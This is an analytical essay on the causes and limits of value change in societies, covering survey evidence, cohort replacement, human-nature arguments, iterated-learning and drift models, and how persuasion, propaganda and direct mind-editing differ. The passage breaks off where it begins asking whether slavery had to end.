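# Persuasion, propaganda and direct mind-editing as causes of value change in future societies

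## What does it mean for a society's values to change?

A society's values are the general aims and standards that guide its members' choices, such as safety, obedience, wealth, the welfare of strangers and loyalty to custom. They differ between countries and centuries. Many people still expect future generations to want roughly what people want now, because they will share the same human nature, the psychological dispositions that nearly all humans have through their biology. Whether this human-nature argument holds depends partly on plasticity, the degree to which upbringing, culture and circumstances can change what people value. It also depends on means of influence that earlier societies lacked, such as persuasion by machines, interventions in the brain, and perhaps one day minds that run as software.

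Researchers use the word "values" more narrowly than people do in everyday speech. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, in *Basic Human Values*, defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, differ in importance and serve as guiding principles in a person's life. An opinion is a view on one issue, such as whether a law should pass. A person's opinion can change while her values stay the same, if she learns a new fact or her party changes its position. A norm is a shared expectation about how to behave in a particular setting, and people can follow a norm without caring about it.

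Behaviour can also change while values stay the same. Suppose a city triples its parking charges and a third of its drivers switch to the bus. Those drivers may say they care about nature, comfort and thrift exactly as much as they did before. When the city drops the charges, they go back to driving.

A society's opinions can change a lot without it being clear which values changed, if any. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, note that over 40 percent of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage in 1972. Three decades later, so few did that the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, dropped the question. Americans may have come to care more about equality, or many may have cared about it all along and stopped making an exception for interracial marriage. Two people can also both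 value loyalty but disagree about what it requires, as Steinert (2023) points out in *Psychology and Value*. A society might therefore keep using the same words for its values but change how it acts on them.

### The circle of basic values

Schwartz derives ten basic values from three requirements he considers universal: the biological needs of individuals, the need to coordinate with other people, and the survival and welfare of groups.

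| Value | What the person aims at | Place on the circle |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thinking and acting independently | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Novelty, excitement, challenge | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Between openness and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success by the standards of one's society | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
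| Security | Safety and stability, for oneself and for society | Conservation |
| Conformity | Holding back impulses that would upset others or break rules | Conservation |
| Tradition | Keeping to inherited customs and religion | Conservation |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people close by | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | Self-transcendence |

Schwartz arranges values in a circle according to which ones conflict. Neighbouring values share a motive, so a single act can serve both power and achievement. Openness to change conflicts with conservation, and self-enhancement with self-transcendence, so these sit on opposite sides. Schwartz (2022) notes that people do pursue opposed values, but in different acts and at different times. When one value becomes more important to people, its neighbours tend to as well, while opposed values tend to become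 less important. Steinert reports that after the attacks of September 11, Finnish students gave more weight to security and less to openness, but the change soon faded.

Two questionnaires measure a person's values. The Schwartz Value Survey lists 56 or 57 items, such as "equality" and "pleasure", and respondents rate each as a guiding principle in their life, from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance). The Portrait Values Questionnaire describes 40 people in a sentence or two each, without mentioning values, and respondents mark how much each person resembles them. Someone who says he resembles a man who wants to be rich scores higher on power.

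Some people rate every value high, so researchers usually subtract each person's average rating from their individual ratings. A respondent with an average of 5 who rates security 6 and stimulation 4 scores +1 and −1. A respondent with an average of 3 who rates them 4 and 2 gets the same scores. Smallenbroek and Stanciu (2024), in *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, describe this as the customary way to measure relative importance. However, these scores cannot show whether a person has come to care more, or less, about everything at once.

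How people act seems to depend on how important a value is to them relative to their other values. In an experiment reported by Schwartz, 90 participants in Israel filled in the survey and then divided money between themselves and an unnamed member of their group. Among those who rated benevolence high and power low, 87 percent chose the cooperative split. In each of the other rating groups, including people who rated both values high, 35 to 43 percent did.

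Schwartz found the circular structure in samples from 67 nations. *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* puts the number of countries above 80 but notes that results from Chinese samples have been inconsistent. Even if the structure were universal, it would constrain value change less than it may seem to, because a society could still change which of the competing values it prioritizes.

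A later version of the theory divides the same circle into nineteen narrower values. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) uses this version and distinguishes a person's enduring hierarchy of values, which changes over years, from the priorities active during a single judgement, which a short conversation can shift temporarily. A lasting change of values is a change in the hierarchy.

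### Drift, reflection and lock-in

A woman reads the arguments about animal suffering, checks the facts, thinks about them for a year and comes to give animals more weight. If she would still approve of the change after informed and careful thought, it has her reflective endorsement. A man takes a job among people who live for status, and ten years later status matters more to him than his friends do, though he never weighed one against the other. This is value drift, a change in values that does not come from reasoning the person would endorse. The term refers only to how the change came about, so drift can also leave someone kinder or wiser.

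Value lock-in is when one set of values stays in place for a very long time. A society's values could drift for a century and then be locked in. A society could also lock in values that its members had reached by honest reflection, and their descendants would lose the chance to reflect on those values themselves.

With whole populations the line is harder to draw, because the average can move although no member has either reasoned or drifted.

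### Four ways an average can move

A society's values may change because individuals change their minds, or because older people die and younger people with different values take their place, which demographers and sociologists call cohort replacement. Values may also shift because some groups grow faster than others, through births or migration. Or someone may alter minds directly, by acting on the brain or by rewriting the program of an emulation, a hypothetical software copy of a particular human brain that thinks as the original did.

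Cohort replacement is easy to underrate, and a small calculation helps. Let 40 percent of adults hold some value. Over a decade 15 percent of adults die and an equal number of newcomers reach adulthood. Of those who die, 25 percent held the value; of the newcomers, 70 percent do. For every hundred adults:

40 − (15 × 0.25) + (15 × 0.70) = 40 − 3.75 + 10.5 = 46.75

The share has risen to 46.75 percent without anyone changing their mind. In general, the change equals r × (n − d), where r is the fraction of adults replaced, n the share of newcomers who hold the value and d the share among those who die. For persuasion alone to produce the same 6.75-point rise, more than one in nine of the people who lacked the value would have to adopt it, even if nobody who held it gave it up. But r also limits the change. If 15 percent of adults are replaced in a decade, the share rises by only 15 points even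 if all the newcomers hold the value and none of the people they replace did.

A society's values can also change because one group grows faster than another. Suppose a fifth of the population belongs to a religious community in which 80 percent hold the value, compared with 30 percent of everyone else. The overall share is again 40 percent. If the community grows by half while the rest of the population stays the same size, and the community's children resemble their parents, the overall share rises to about 43.6 percent. This can happen without any difference between young and old within either group.

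Direct mind-editing would not have these limits. How fast it changed a society's values would depend on how many minds it could reach and how reliably it worked.

### Do adults revise their outlook?

Sociologists can measure how much individual change and cohort replacement each contribute by using panel surveys, in which the same people answer the same questions several times. Kiley and Vaisey compare two models. In the active updating model, a person's answer is their previous answer plus the effect of whatever has happened since, and the change lasts: y(t) = y(t−1) + v(t). In the settled dispositions model, each person has a baseline U, formed earlier, and events move their answer away from it only temporarily: y(t) = U + v(t). Three interviews are enough to distinguish the models, because the second interview predicts the third better than the first does if people update, whereas both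 predict it equally well if people are settled.

One example is a survey question about whether a woman pregnant through rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 respondents, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all of these changes were noise or passing mood, about half (129) would have given the new answer again at the third interview, but 147 did. The surplus of 18 people, under 1 percent of the sample, is the evidence of lasting change.

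Of 183 questions about attitudes and habits asked between 2006 and 2014, about 40 percent showed no sign of people updating their answers, and none showed lasting change in more than 5 percent of the sample. Where age made a difference, those who changed were mostly thirty or younger. On some questions, such as whether people can be trusted, people over thirty showed no sign of updating. Habits with outside support, such as churchgoing or gun ownership, were more likely to show lasting change than private attitudes.

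This method has a gap that matters for propaganda. If something pushes everybody the same way at once, the method counts the push as a change in the overall average, not as updating. *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021) presents a second test that can detect such a shift. A model of settled dispositions fitted better in 71 percent of 536 comparisons and a model of active updating in 16 percent, with the rest unclear. A stricter model, with no updating and no change in the average, still fitted acceptably in 83 percent of the comparisons. This makes a large common shift unlikely, at least within four years.

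Four years is short, though. Lersch's *Change in personal culture over the life course (2023)* used longer panels from five countries and 428 measures, and found that adults do change lastingly as they move through life. These changes are small, which mostly resolves the apparent contradiction. Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, put Lersch's average at 0.07 standard deviations in ten years. They also analyzed 609 items from seven panels to estimate how much of the variation, excluding noise, came from people changing during the study. The median was about 9 percent and the maximum 26, with views on gender roles and civil liberties near the bottom. The other 91 percent reflects everything that happened to people before their first interview, which for a sixty-year-old can include a marriage and a career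 as well as childhood. *Incremental Predictive Gain from Change*, a conference paper from August 2026, similarly found that allowing for systematic change does little to improve predictions of British adults' answers to several questions.

Most of these items are opinions or habits. The best evidence on values themselves comes from a Dutch study, *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022), which followed 1,599 people for twelve years. The correlation between people's rankings on a given value at the start and at the end averaged 0.44. It was already down to 0.53 after a single year, so much of the apparent change is probably noise in the answers. Lasting change was concentrated in the youngest generation, who came to care more about security and self-direction and less about stimulation and power.

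Smallenbroek and Stanciu object that people who answer every wave of a survey for twelve years may be unusual. They used the same panel but included 10,860 adults aged 25 to 70, and also found that values keep changing after 25, especially in younger adults. Leijen and colleagues report clear differences between generations, but Smallenbroek and Stanciu, who used finer cohorts and controlled for the state of the economy, find few. This disagreement matters for cohort replacement, which changes a society's average values only if newcomers keep values that their elders lack. If young people grow into their parents' priorities, much of the apparent gain disappears.

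The evidence suggests that adults' values are mostly settled and young people's change more easily, which would make schools a better target than voters for anyone who wanted to change a society's values. But this evidence comes from rich and fairly stable countries, where people were exposed to ordinary amounts of influence. Vaisey and Kiley also caution that settled attitudes can still change durably when circumstances do.

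### Persuasion, propaganda, manipulation and direct editing

Ways of changing people's values differ in how much they rely on those people's own judgement. Persuasion in the strict sense relies on it entirely. The persuader offers reasons or evidence, and the listener weighs them and may reject them. Steinert points out that this takes effort from the listener, since it invites people to reconsider what they care about.

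Propaganda is organised, one-sided communication meant to change a population's beliefs or values. Its audience still makes its own judgments, but from information that someone else has selected, all of which may be true. To resist it, a citizen needs access to opposing views more than cleverness.

Manipulation bypasses or exploits a person's judgement instead of engaging it, for instance by using a fear or habit that the person has not noticed. In priming experiments, psychologists activate an idea without the subject's knowledge. This is a mild way of bypassing judgement, though Steinert thinks priming is unlikely to produce lasting change. Real campaigns mix these methods, and much propaganda is also manipulative.

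Direct editing changes values by altering a person's brain, or the software of a mind, without giving her reasons or experiences, so she has no argument to answer or trick to spot. If she later approves of her new values, she is judging them with a mind that the edit has already changed.

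## Why might a shared human nature limit how far values drift?

Suppose a government wanted parents to care no more for their own children than for anyone else's. People who think human nature limits how far values can change would expect this to fail, but could do so for any of three reasons. Biology might make such impartiality impossible, whatever parents were taught. It might only make impartiality hard to teach, so that parents began to favour their own children again whenever the government eased its efforts. Or the government might succeed for a while, but parents who thought carefully about how they had changed would want their old feelings back.

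A shared human nature might limit how far values drift by setting hard bounds on them, by strongly biasing people towards certain values, or by leading people to converge on similar values when they reflect. A government could overcome a bias through enough years of widespread schooling, and it could prevent convergence by keeping people from reflecting. A hard bound would withstand both, but only while the biology behind it stayed the same.

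### Why humans share so much of their psychology

All of these claims require humans to have much the same mental equipment. Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*, gives a genetic reason to think they do. A complex adaptation, such as the brain circuits behind fear, depends on many genes working together. If gene B only helps people who also carry gene A, natural selection barely favours B until A is common. If an adaptation needs six independently inherited genes, each carried by a tenth of the population, only one person in a million (0.1⁶) would be expected to have all six, so the genes help almost nobody and do not spread. By the time an adaptation has dozens of working parts, nearly everyone has it. People still differ in single genes that adjust the shared equipment, just as two birds can both have wings but one can have smoother feathers. Yudkowsky makes an exception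 for differences between the sexes.

Some readers of the essay thought this too strict. Gene B can spread when only a fifth of the population carries A, provided it doesn't harm those without A, and selection can maintain several variants if each does best while it is rare. The argument therefore supports a largely common design with some lasting variation. In *On Universality and Uniqueness*, the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides similarly treat both the universals and the genetic differences between individuals as products of evolution.

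People with similar brains can still hold different ideas. When a reader asked whether the same reasoning applied to ideas, someone who appears to be Yudkowsky replied that it did not, because people can redesign many parts of a culture at once. Another reader, Z. M. Davis, pointed out that if a moral position were contrary to human nature, no human could hold it. Humans have sincerely approved of slavery and human sacrifice, so human nature does not rule out future societies approving of them again.

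### The genetic leash

The best-known case for hard limits on how far human values can drift comes from the biologist E. O. Wilson. In a 1979 lecture, *Comparative Social Theory*, he imagined a civilisation of termites whose philosophers found it self-evident that darkness is lovely, that workers who reproduce are evil and that the sick should gladly let others eat them. Wilson wanted to show that human moralities cover only a small part of the range of possible ones. He thought people overlook this because they compare human societies only with each other.

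Wilson then argued that culture could never break free of biology: "The genes hold culture on a leash." He reasoned that if a custom leads people to destroy themselves or remain childless, those with an inherited tendency to resist it leave more descendants, so natural selection spreads the tendency. He thought the leash was short for eating, facial expressions and sexual interest, and long for dress, ritual and art. In his book *On Human Nature*, quoted in Metanexus' *Genes and the Adapted Mind*, he simply called it "very long".

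A formula that animal breeders use gives an idea of how fast such a leash could tighten:

R = h² × S

Here S is the gap between the average parent, counting each parent once per child, and the average member of the population. h² is heritability, the share of the variation in a trait that comes from genetic differences, and R is the change in the next generation. If resistance to some self-destructive custom has a heritability of 0.4, and parents are 0.1 standard deviations more resistant than average, resistance rises by 0.04 standard deviations per generation. At that rate, a rise of one full standard deviation takes 25 generations, or about 750 years, whereas a government can rewrite a school curriculum in a year. Wilson similarly thought that moderate selection could mostly replace one gene with another in ten generations, but that new and complex patterns of behaviour might need hundreds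 or thousands.

Selection also works against only the values that lead people to have fewer descendants. Reverence for a ruler or contempt for foreigners need not have that effect, though some writers have used evolutionary reasoning to argue that no tyranny could last forever. A culture can also sustain a value that leaves its holders with no descendants. Benedictine monks have no children, but their order has survived for about fifteen centuries by recruiting new members.

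Wilson also mentioned a faster mechanism. He expected that people who lived against their innate motives for long would become dissatisfied and their societies unstable. He also predicted that family loyalty would continue to erode egalitarian communes. The mechanism could work within a lifetime, but only if people can recognise their dissatisfaction and act on it.

He did not think the bounds were permanent. He said humans could use genetic manipulation to "change human nature into something else" over many generations, and they would have to choose the new direction using motives inherited from the old nature.

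### Biases towards some values

Wilson later used milder language. In a 1998 passage that opens *Human Sociobiology*, a book chapter about his ideas, he defined human nature as the inherited regularities of mental development that "bias cultural evolution in one direction as opposed to another". Such a bias makes some values easier to acquire and keep than others, without ruling any out.

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, argued in a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum that biology creates "at least very strong biases toward certain values (if not hard constraints)". He was responding to the economist Robin Hanson, who sees no obvious limit to the values that human culture can produce. When another participant asked whether human values would drift arbitrarily far without new technology, Garfinkel answered, "Certainly not arbitrarily far."

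Garfinkel also thinks that technology and economics have changed societies far more than random drift has. He argues that people became less egalitarian and fonder of slavery largely because they had taken up farming, rather than the reverse. A strong bias is therefore compatible with large changes in what societies approve of. He also suggests that drift could matter more in future if competition between societies weakens.

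According to *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, genes can favour particular values only indirectly. Genes could wire a detector for cute faces to the nerve cells of the eye, because those cells are in a predictable place in everyone. They could not easily do the same for the thought that someone outranks you, because each brain learns that concept for itself and where it is stored isn't fixed in advance. If this is right, people inherit fairly simple rewards and ways of learning, and acquire most of their values from experience. A child who enjoys warmth, faces and approval will usually grow up to care about other people. But this tendency depends on what the child's surroundings connect with those rewards, which a school or a ruler can change.

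Katja Grace, an AI researcher, suggests that the stable part of human values lies deeper than the part that changes. The game designer Frank Lantz paraphrases her conversation with Hanson in *Tales from the Drift Wars*. Grace enjoys broccoli, and she also likes eating food she enjoys. She would not mind if her tastes changed, but she would mind no longer wanting food she enjoys. Similarly, a society might replace many of its instrumental values, which serve some other aim, while its members continue to want happiness. Grace suggests that humans could not have just any values, perhaps because they are a particular kind of biological creature.

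Hanson replies that people rarely know which of their aims are fundamental. They cannot say whether they want profits in order to be liked or the reverse. He also asks how abstract a core value should be. Someone might accept the loss of a favourite song if people still liked hip hop, the loss of hip hop if they still liked music, and the loss of music if they still enjoyed something complex and skilful. Fewer changes count as a loss at each step, and Hanson sees no principle for deciding where to stop.

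Grace's position has a serious problem as a forecast, because unless she says in advance which values are core, she can classify any change as merely instrumental. Schwartz's ten basic values would give her a fixed list, and people in most countries do seem to recognise all ten. But if a society moved power from the bottom of its priorities to the top, few people today would be reassured that it still had the same ten values.

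### Would people agree if they reflected?

According to the convergence claim, values can drift, but people's shared psychology would lead them to similar conclusions if they had enough information and time to think. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, defends something close to this in another of the conversations that Lantz paraphrases. He expects that an average ancient Greek or Egyptian brought to the present would recover from the shock and see a great deal of good in today's world. He thinks most such visitors would, on reflection, accept the end of slavery, and that a worshipper of Apollo would stop worshipping on learning that it brought no benefits. Hanson replies that they might still mourn their gods, their family lines and the respect they once showed their elders, among other things.

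Nobody can run this experiment, and its result would be hard to interpret anyway, because a visitor who stayed among people with modern values might come to share them simply by fitting in. Hanson thinks most people acquire new values this way, and that arguments have little to do with it.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises a deeper objection in his essay *An even deeper atheism*. Yudkowsky worries that value is fragile, meaning that if a very powerful artificial mind relentlessly pursues goals slightly different from the right ones, the result may be worth almost nothing. Carlsmith asks why the same worry should not apply to humans. Humans have similar bodies, genes, brains and upbringings, but he calls the idea that this is enough to make their values converge a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis".

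Moral theories that agree about everyday cases can still disagree about extreme ones. Classical utilitarians want the greatest possible balance of happiness over suffering, while negative utilitarians want as little suffering as possible. Both would treat a sick child, but with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with happy beings and negative utilitarians might prefer it empty. Carlsmith borrows a comparison from the blogger Scott Alexander, who likens moral theories to the train lines of the San Francisco Bay Area. Several lines share a track across the city, so it doesn't matter which one a passenger takes until they split and run to opposite ends of the map.

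Reflection might not bring such people together. If there are no moral facts to discover, as Yudkowsky and many others believe, reflection can make someone's values more consistent, but the values they end up with still depend on the ones they started with. Selfish people are a simpler case. If Bob wants good things for himself and Sally wants them for herself, they could both reflect perfectly and still disagree about who should have them.

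None of this proves that humans would diverge. Carlsmith himself thinks many people would use great power fairly well, and his examples of divergence mostly involve power that nobody has ever had. People also care whether others achieve their aims. If one of Alice's aims is for Bob to achieve his, their aims stay connected however far each pursues their own. Whether that concern would survive reflection is an empirical question that the evidence does not yet settle.

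Even if the members of a society would agree on values after long reflection, the society's values can drift for centuries if they never get the chance to reflect.

### What every known society has in common

The anthropologist Donald Brown compiled a list of traits found in every recorded culture. *Human universal*, a LessWrong wiki entry, puts their number at over a hundred. Yudkowsky gives humour, storytelling, marriage, promises, secrets and sexual jealousy as examples, and notes that anthropologists rarely bother to report that a newly studied tribe has them. He adds that people everywhere seem to show joy, sadness, fear, disgust, anger and surprise with the same facial expressions.

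This is good evidence that a common psychology exists, but weaker evidence that it limits what societies value, because most of the universals concern the form of social life and don't determine its content. Every society tells stories, but the heroes may be saints or conquerors. Marriage can join two equals or transfer a girl of twelve from one household to another.

For *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Oliver Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse searched ethnographic records of 60 societies for moral judgements about seven kinds of cooperative behaviour: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting others' property. In 961 of the 962 cases they found, people considered the behaviour morally good. The exception was in Chuuk, in Micronesia, where openly taking things from others could be admired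 as a show of dominance.

The agreement extends across societies that had little contact with each other, but it concerns broad types of behaviour and does not show how societies rank the norms. Two societies can both admire helping one's group even if one defines the group as humanity and the other as a clan at war with its neighbours. A propagandist can make people do terrible things without abolishing any of the seven norms, since they include loyalty, bravery and deference to superiors.

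Schwartz's circle of values recurs in most countries, but it likewise leaves open which values a society puts first. Those priorities also turn out to be similar across countries. In *Value Hierarchies Across Cultures* (2001), Schwartz and Anat Bardi compared average rankings in dozens of nations and found that benevolence, self-direction and universalism usually came top, while power, tradition and stimulation usually came bottom. Such similar rankings would be surprising if human values had no anchor. One possible anchor is biology, and another is living in groups, since any society needs members who look after each other and would suffer if most of them put power first.

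All this evidence comes from societies that developed under roughly the same conditions. Their members had unaltered human brains, learned from parents and neighbours, and died within about a century. A value that recurred in 60 such societies might not recur in one where a single authority controlled everything that children saw.

### Why heritability is not a limit

Twin studies offer a different kind of evidence. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share about half of the genes on which people differ, so if identical twins resemble each other more, genetic differences probably contribute. In the simplest calculation, heritability is twice the difference between the correlation for identical twins and the correlation for fraternal twins. John Alford, Carolyn Funk and John Hibbing applied this to American twins in *Are Political Orientations Genetically Transmitted?*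 (2005). On an index of political attitudes, the correlation was about 0.65 for identical twins and 0.43 for fraternal twins, which gives a heritability of about 0.44. This estimate is too high if people treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins in ways that affect their politics.

Peter Hatemi and colleagues (2009) found that family upbringing accounts for most of the resemblance between twins' political attitudes while they live at home, and that genetic influence appears only around age twenty. Some of what parents teach seems to fade after their children leave home.

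In *The heritability of human values*, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller uses behaviour genetics to criticise Shard Theory, the theory that people build their values by learning from simple inborn rewards. But a value can be both heritable and learned. If some people's genes make approval feel slightly more rewarding, for example, those people may learn to care more about conformity.

It is tempting to conclude that if 40 percent of the variation in an attitude is genetic, culture can change only the other 60 percent. This is a mistake, because heritability describes the differences between people in a particular population at a particular time:

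h² = genetic variance / (genetic variance + environmental variance)

If a campaign raised everyone's respect for authority by two points, the average would rise, but the differences between people would stay the same, and so would the heritability. Something like this has happened with height, which is about 80 percent heritable in rich countries. South Korean women born in 1996 still grew about 20 centimetres taller than those born a century earlier, far too fast for genetic change to explain.

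Indoctrination could raise the heritability of an attitude. Suppose its genetic variance is 4 and its environmental variance is 6, so that heritability is 0.4. If a government then reduces the environmental variance to 2 by sending every child to the same kind of school and showing them the same films, heritability rises to 4/6, or 0.67. Genes would account for more of the remaining differences in a twin study, even though the environment would influence the average attitude more than before.

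A trait can also have low heritability even though genes produce it. People are born with ten fingers because of their genes, but most differences in finger number come from accidents, so the heritability of finger number is low. A value that biology gave to everyone could likewise show almost no heritability. The universals are therefore better evidence for a shared human nature than twin studies are. Heritability matters to Wilson's argument only because selection needs genetic differences to work on.

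### How learners can restore a value

A bias that is weak in each person can still have a strong effect over the long run. Tom Griffiths and Michael Kalish showed this in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (2007) by studying chains of learners in which each person learns from someone who learned in the same way. Every learner starts with the same prior, the probability they give to each possibility before seeing any evidence. Each learner then observes a teacher's behaviour, updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, and adopts one of the possibilities at random according to the updated probabilities. Griffiths and Kalish proved that, under fairly general conditions, the population ends up reflecting the prior, whatever people believed at the start.

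Their paper was about language, but the same mathematics can illustrate values. Let A be the view that strangers' welfare matters and B the view that it does not. Each child has a prior of 0.8 for A and watches one adult, whose behaviour reflects the adult's real value 90 percent of the time. After seeing behaviour typical of A, the child's probability for A is

(0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) = 0.973

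and after seeing behaviour typical of B it is

(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.308.

A child who learns from an adult with value B therefore adopts A with probability 0.1 × 0.973 + 0.9 × 0.308, or about 0.374. For a child who learns from an adult with value A, the figure is about 0.906. If x is the share of adults who hold A, the share in the next generation is

x′ = 0.374 + 0.532x.

If nobody in a society holds A at first, the share who hold it rises to 37 percent after one generation, 57 percent after two and 68 percent after three, and eventually settles at the prior, 80 percent. The gap between the share and the prior shrinks by nearly half each generation.

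| Case | Start | 1st generation | 2nd | 3rd | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior 0.8, behaviour 90% reliable | 0% | 37% | 57% | 68% | 80% |
| Prior 0.8, behaviour 99% reliable | 0% | 5% | 9% | 14% | 80% |
| Prior edited to 0.2, behaviour 90% reliable | 80% | 52% | 37% | 29% | 20% |
| Prior 0.8, learners pick the likeliest value | 0% | 10% | 18% | 24% | 50% |

The recovery happens because children learn imperfectly and fill in what they miss from their own dispositions. When behaviour is 99 percent reliable, the long-run result is the same, but the gap takes about eleven generations, or more than three centuries, to halve. A society that became very good at passing on its values would weaken the pull of human nature for a long time without changing human nature itself.

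Someone who controls what children see can also overwhelm their prior. If every child sees two separate acts typical of B, only about 5 percent will adopt A, and after three such acts about half of one percent will. This assumes children take each act as honest evidence. If the controller stops staging such acts, 40 percent of the next generation adopts A even when only 5 percent of their elders hold it. But if the controller edits the prior probability of A to 0.2, the same learning process moves the share of people who hold A towards 20 percent and keeps it there.

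The result depends heavily on how people choose. Suppose learners always adopt the value that seems most likely, instead of choosing at random in proportion to the probabilities. With a prior of 0.8 for A, a single observation outweighs the prior, so children copy what they see and the population ends up evenly split. The same would happen with a prior of 0.7 or 0.2. But if the prior exceeded 0.9, every child would adopt A whatever they saw. A small change in human dispositions could therefore have no effect on the population's values or determine them completely, depending on whether it crossed a threshold.

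Experiments with people give the model some support. Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky (2007) had participants learn how one quantity depended on another, and used each person's answers to teach the next. Within a few learners, most chains produced a rising straight line, even when the first person had studied a very different pattern. Nobody knows whether people learn moral values this way, and nobody has measured a human prior for caring about strangers.

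### Pull, push and random shocks

A second model makes it easier to compare random drift, propaganda and direct editing. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are not estimates. Let x be the average importance that a society gives to some value, measured in standard deviations of the differences between people today. Over a short time dt, it changes by

dx = θ(μ − x)dt + u dt + σ dW.

The resting point μ is the level the population returns to when nothing pushes it, and θ is the strength of the pull back to that level. The term u is a steady push, such as propaganda. The last term stands for random shocks of typical size σ, such as wars, prophets and fashions.

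The learning model, with 90 percent reliable behaviour and generations of 30 years, corresponds to a pull θ of about 0.02 per year. Suppose that μ is zero, there is no push, σ is 0.1, and many societies begin alike but suffer different shocks. They move apart at first, but their spread levels off at a standard deviation of σ/√(2θ), which here is 0.5. With no pull, the spread would be σ√t after t years and would grow without limit, reaching 1 after a century, about 3 after a thousand years and 10 after ten thousand. Any pull, however weak, prevents this unlimited growth. It does not set a hard bound, because a rare run of shocks can still carry a society far from μ.

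A push of 0.03 per year moves the average towards μ + u/θ, a shift of 1.5 standard deviations, and holds it there for as long as the push continues. After the push ends, half of the shift disappears in about 35 years and nine tenths in about 115. Doubling the push doubles the shift, with no upper limit. If more reliable teaching reduces the pull from 0.02 to 0.002, the same push eventually produces a shift of 15 standard deviations, and half of it remains nearly 350 years after the push ends.

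Human nature could limit drift by pulling people's values back to a baseline, but only if biology sets that baseline. Panel surveys of adults do not show that it does, because an adult's baseline already includes the effects of childhood, school and early work. A regime that controlled all of these might move the baseline without altering anyone's biology.

Direct editing would change μ itself. If someone moves the resting point from 0 to 3, the average follows, and the pull that used to correct disturbances now keeps it near 3. People who wanted to restore the old average would have to push against that pull at 0.06 per year, twice the strength of the propaganda in the example, and the average would move back toward 3 whenever they stopped.

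## How far can culture move values without new technology?

A resting point for values limits how far they can drift only if biology sets it, and Robin Hanson argues from history that biology leaves values free to vary widely. In a February 2018 blog post, he wrote that values have changed enormously since everyone lived by foraging. This happened mostly because children grew up in new conditions and took on the values of the people around them, rather than because anyone reasoned their way to new ones. Much the same brains can evidently learn to want very different things, and Hanson sees no obvious limit to the range. He also thinks the changes so far look like a random walk, in which each step is unrelated to the last. If he is right, future people's values could end up any distance from today's without AI or brain editing.

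In 2023 he added that the speed of cultural change has roughly tracked economic growth, which he expects to become more than fifty times faster within a century or so. At fifty times the present pace, a decade would contain 500 years' worth of cultural change, and people would live to see their descendants become strangers to them. This forecast depends on new technology, unlike his claim about range.

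Hanson grants that in one sense values have hardly changed. According to notes on one of his talks in Foresight Institute's *Value Drift & Paretotropism*, people still get hungry and sleepy and need shelter, while their laws and mission statements have changed a great deal. How much values have changed therefore depends on what counts as a value. Customs that now seem monstrous are useful for testing whether values have changed, because a custom can come either from unfamiliar values or from familiar values combined with a mistaken belief.

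### Different values or different beliefs?

Aztec priests killed captives partly because they believed that the sun needed human blood to keep moving. Someone with modern values who shared that belief might have done the same, much as modern governments send conscripts to die to save a country. But a factual mistake does not explain who was killed. *Ritual human sacrifice promoted and sustained the evolution of stratified societies* (Watts et al., 2016) covers 93 traditional Austronesian cultures, from Madagascar to Easter Island, and reports human sacrifice in 25 percent of the egalitarian ones and 67 percent of the most stratified. The victims were usually people of low status, such as slaves, and chiefs or priests usually ordered the killing. The belief probably survived partly because it suited people who valued their own power.

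Aristotle's defence of slavery also relied on a factual mistake about psychology, that some people lack the ability to deliberate and are better off with a master. But the philosopher Bernard Williams argued in *Shame and Necessity* (1993) that few ancient Greeks relied on this theory. Most thought that their way of life needed slaves and that becoming a slave was a terrible misfortune, and they did not ask whether slavery was just. Correcting Aristotle's mistake would not have changed their view. They knew that slaves suffered, but gave that suffering too little weight to count against slavery.

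The philosopher Richard Brandt looked for a difference in values that no difference in factual beliefs could explain. For *Hopi Ethics* (1954) he lived among the Hopi of Arizona, whose children sometimes caught birds, tied them to strings and played with them so roughly that the birds soon died. The adults did not object. Brandt asked whether they believed that birds felt no pain or would be rewarded after death, and found that they believed neither. He concluded that the Hopi and his American readers differed in their basic attitude to animal suffering. Later critics have doubted that an outsider could rule out every relevant belief. The difference is also mild, since many American children at the time pulled the legs off insects.

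None of these peoples seems to have lacked any of Schwartz's ten basic values. They loved their children, honoured their gods and helped their friends. They differed in whose suffering they counted and how much weight they gave it against rank, custom or convenience. This variation is narrower than Hanson's argument requires, but wide enough to include societies that hardly anyone today would want to live in.

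Much of the variation in values might also shrink if people thought harder. In *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, Carlsmith suspects that Hanson overestimates how horrified the ancient Greeks, or hunter-gatherers, would be by present-day values after reflecting on them. His test case is what Aristotle would have said about abolition. If Carlsmith is right, earlier people would have endorsed some of the change that looks like drift, but it would not follow that the change was bound to happen.

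### Did slavery have to end?

Nearly every large society had slaves for most of recorded history, but today no country's law permits owning a person. If economic progress made abolition inevitable, societies' values may be less free to drift than Hanson thinks. If abolition depended on luck, a modern society could just as easily have had slave markets.

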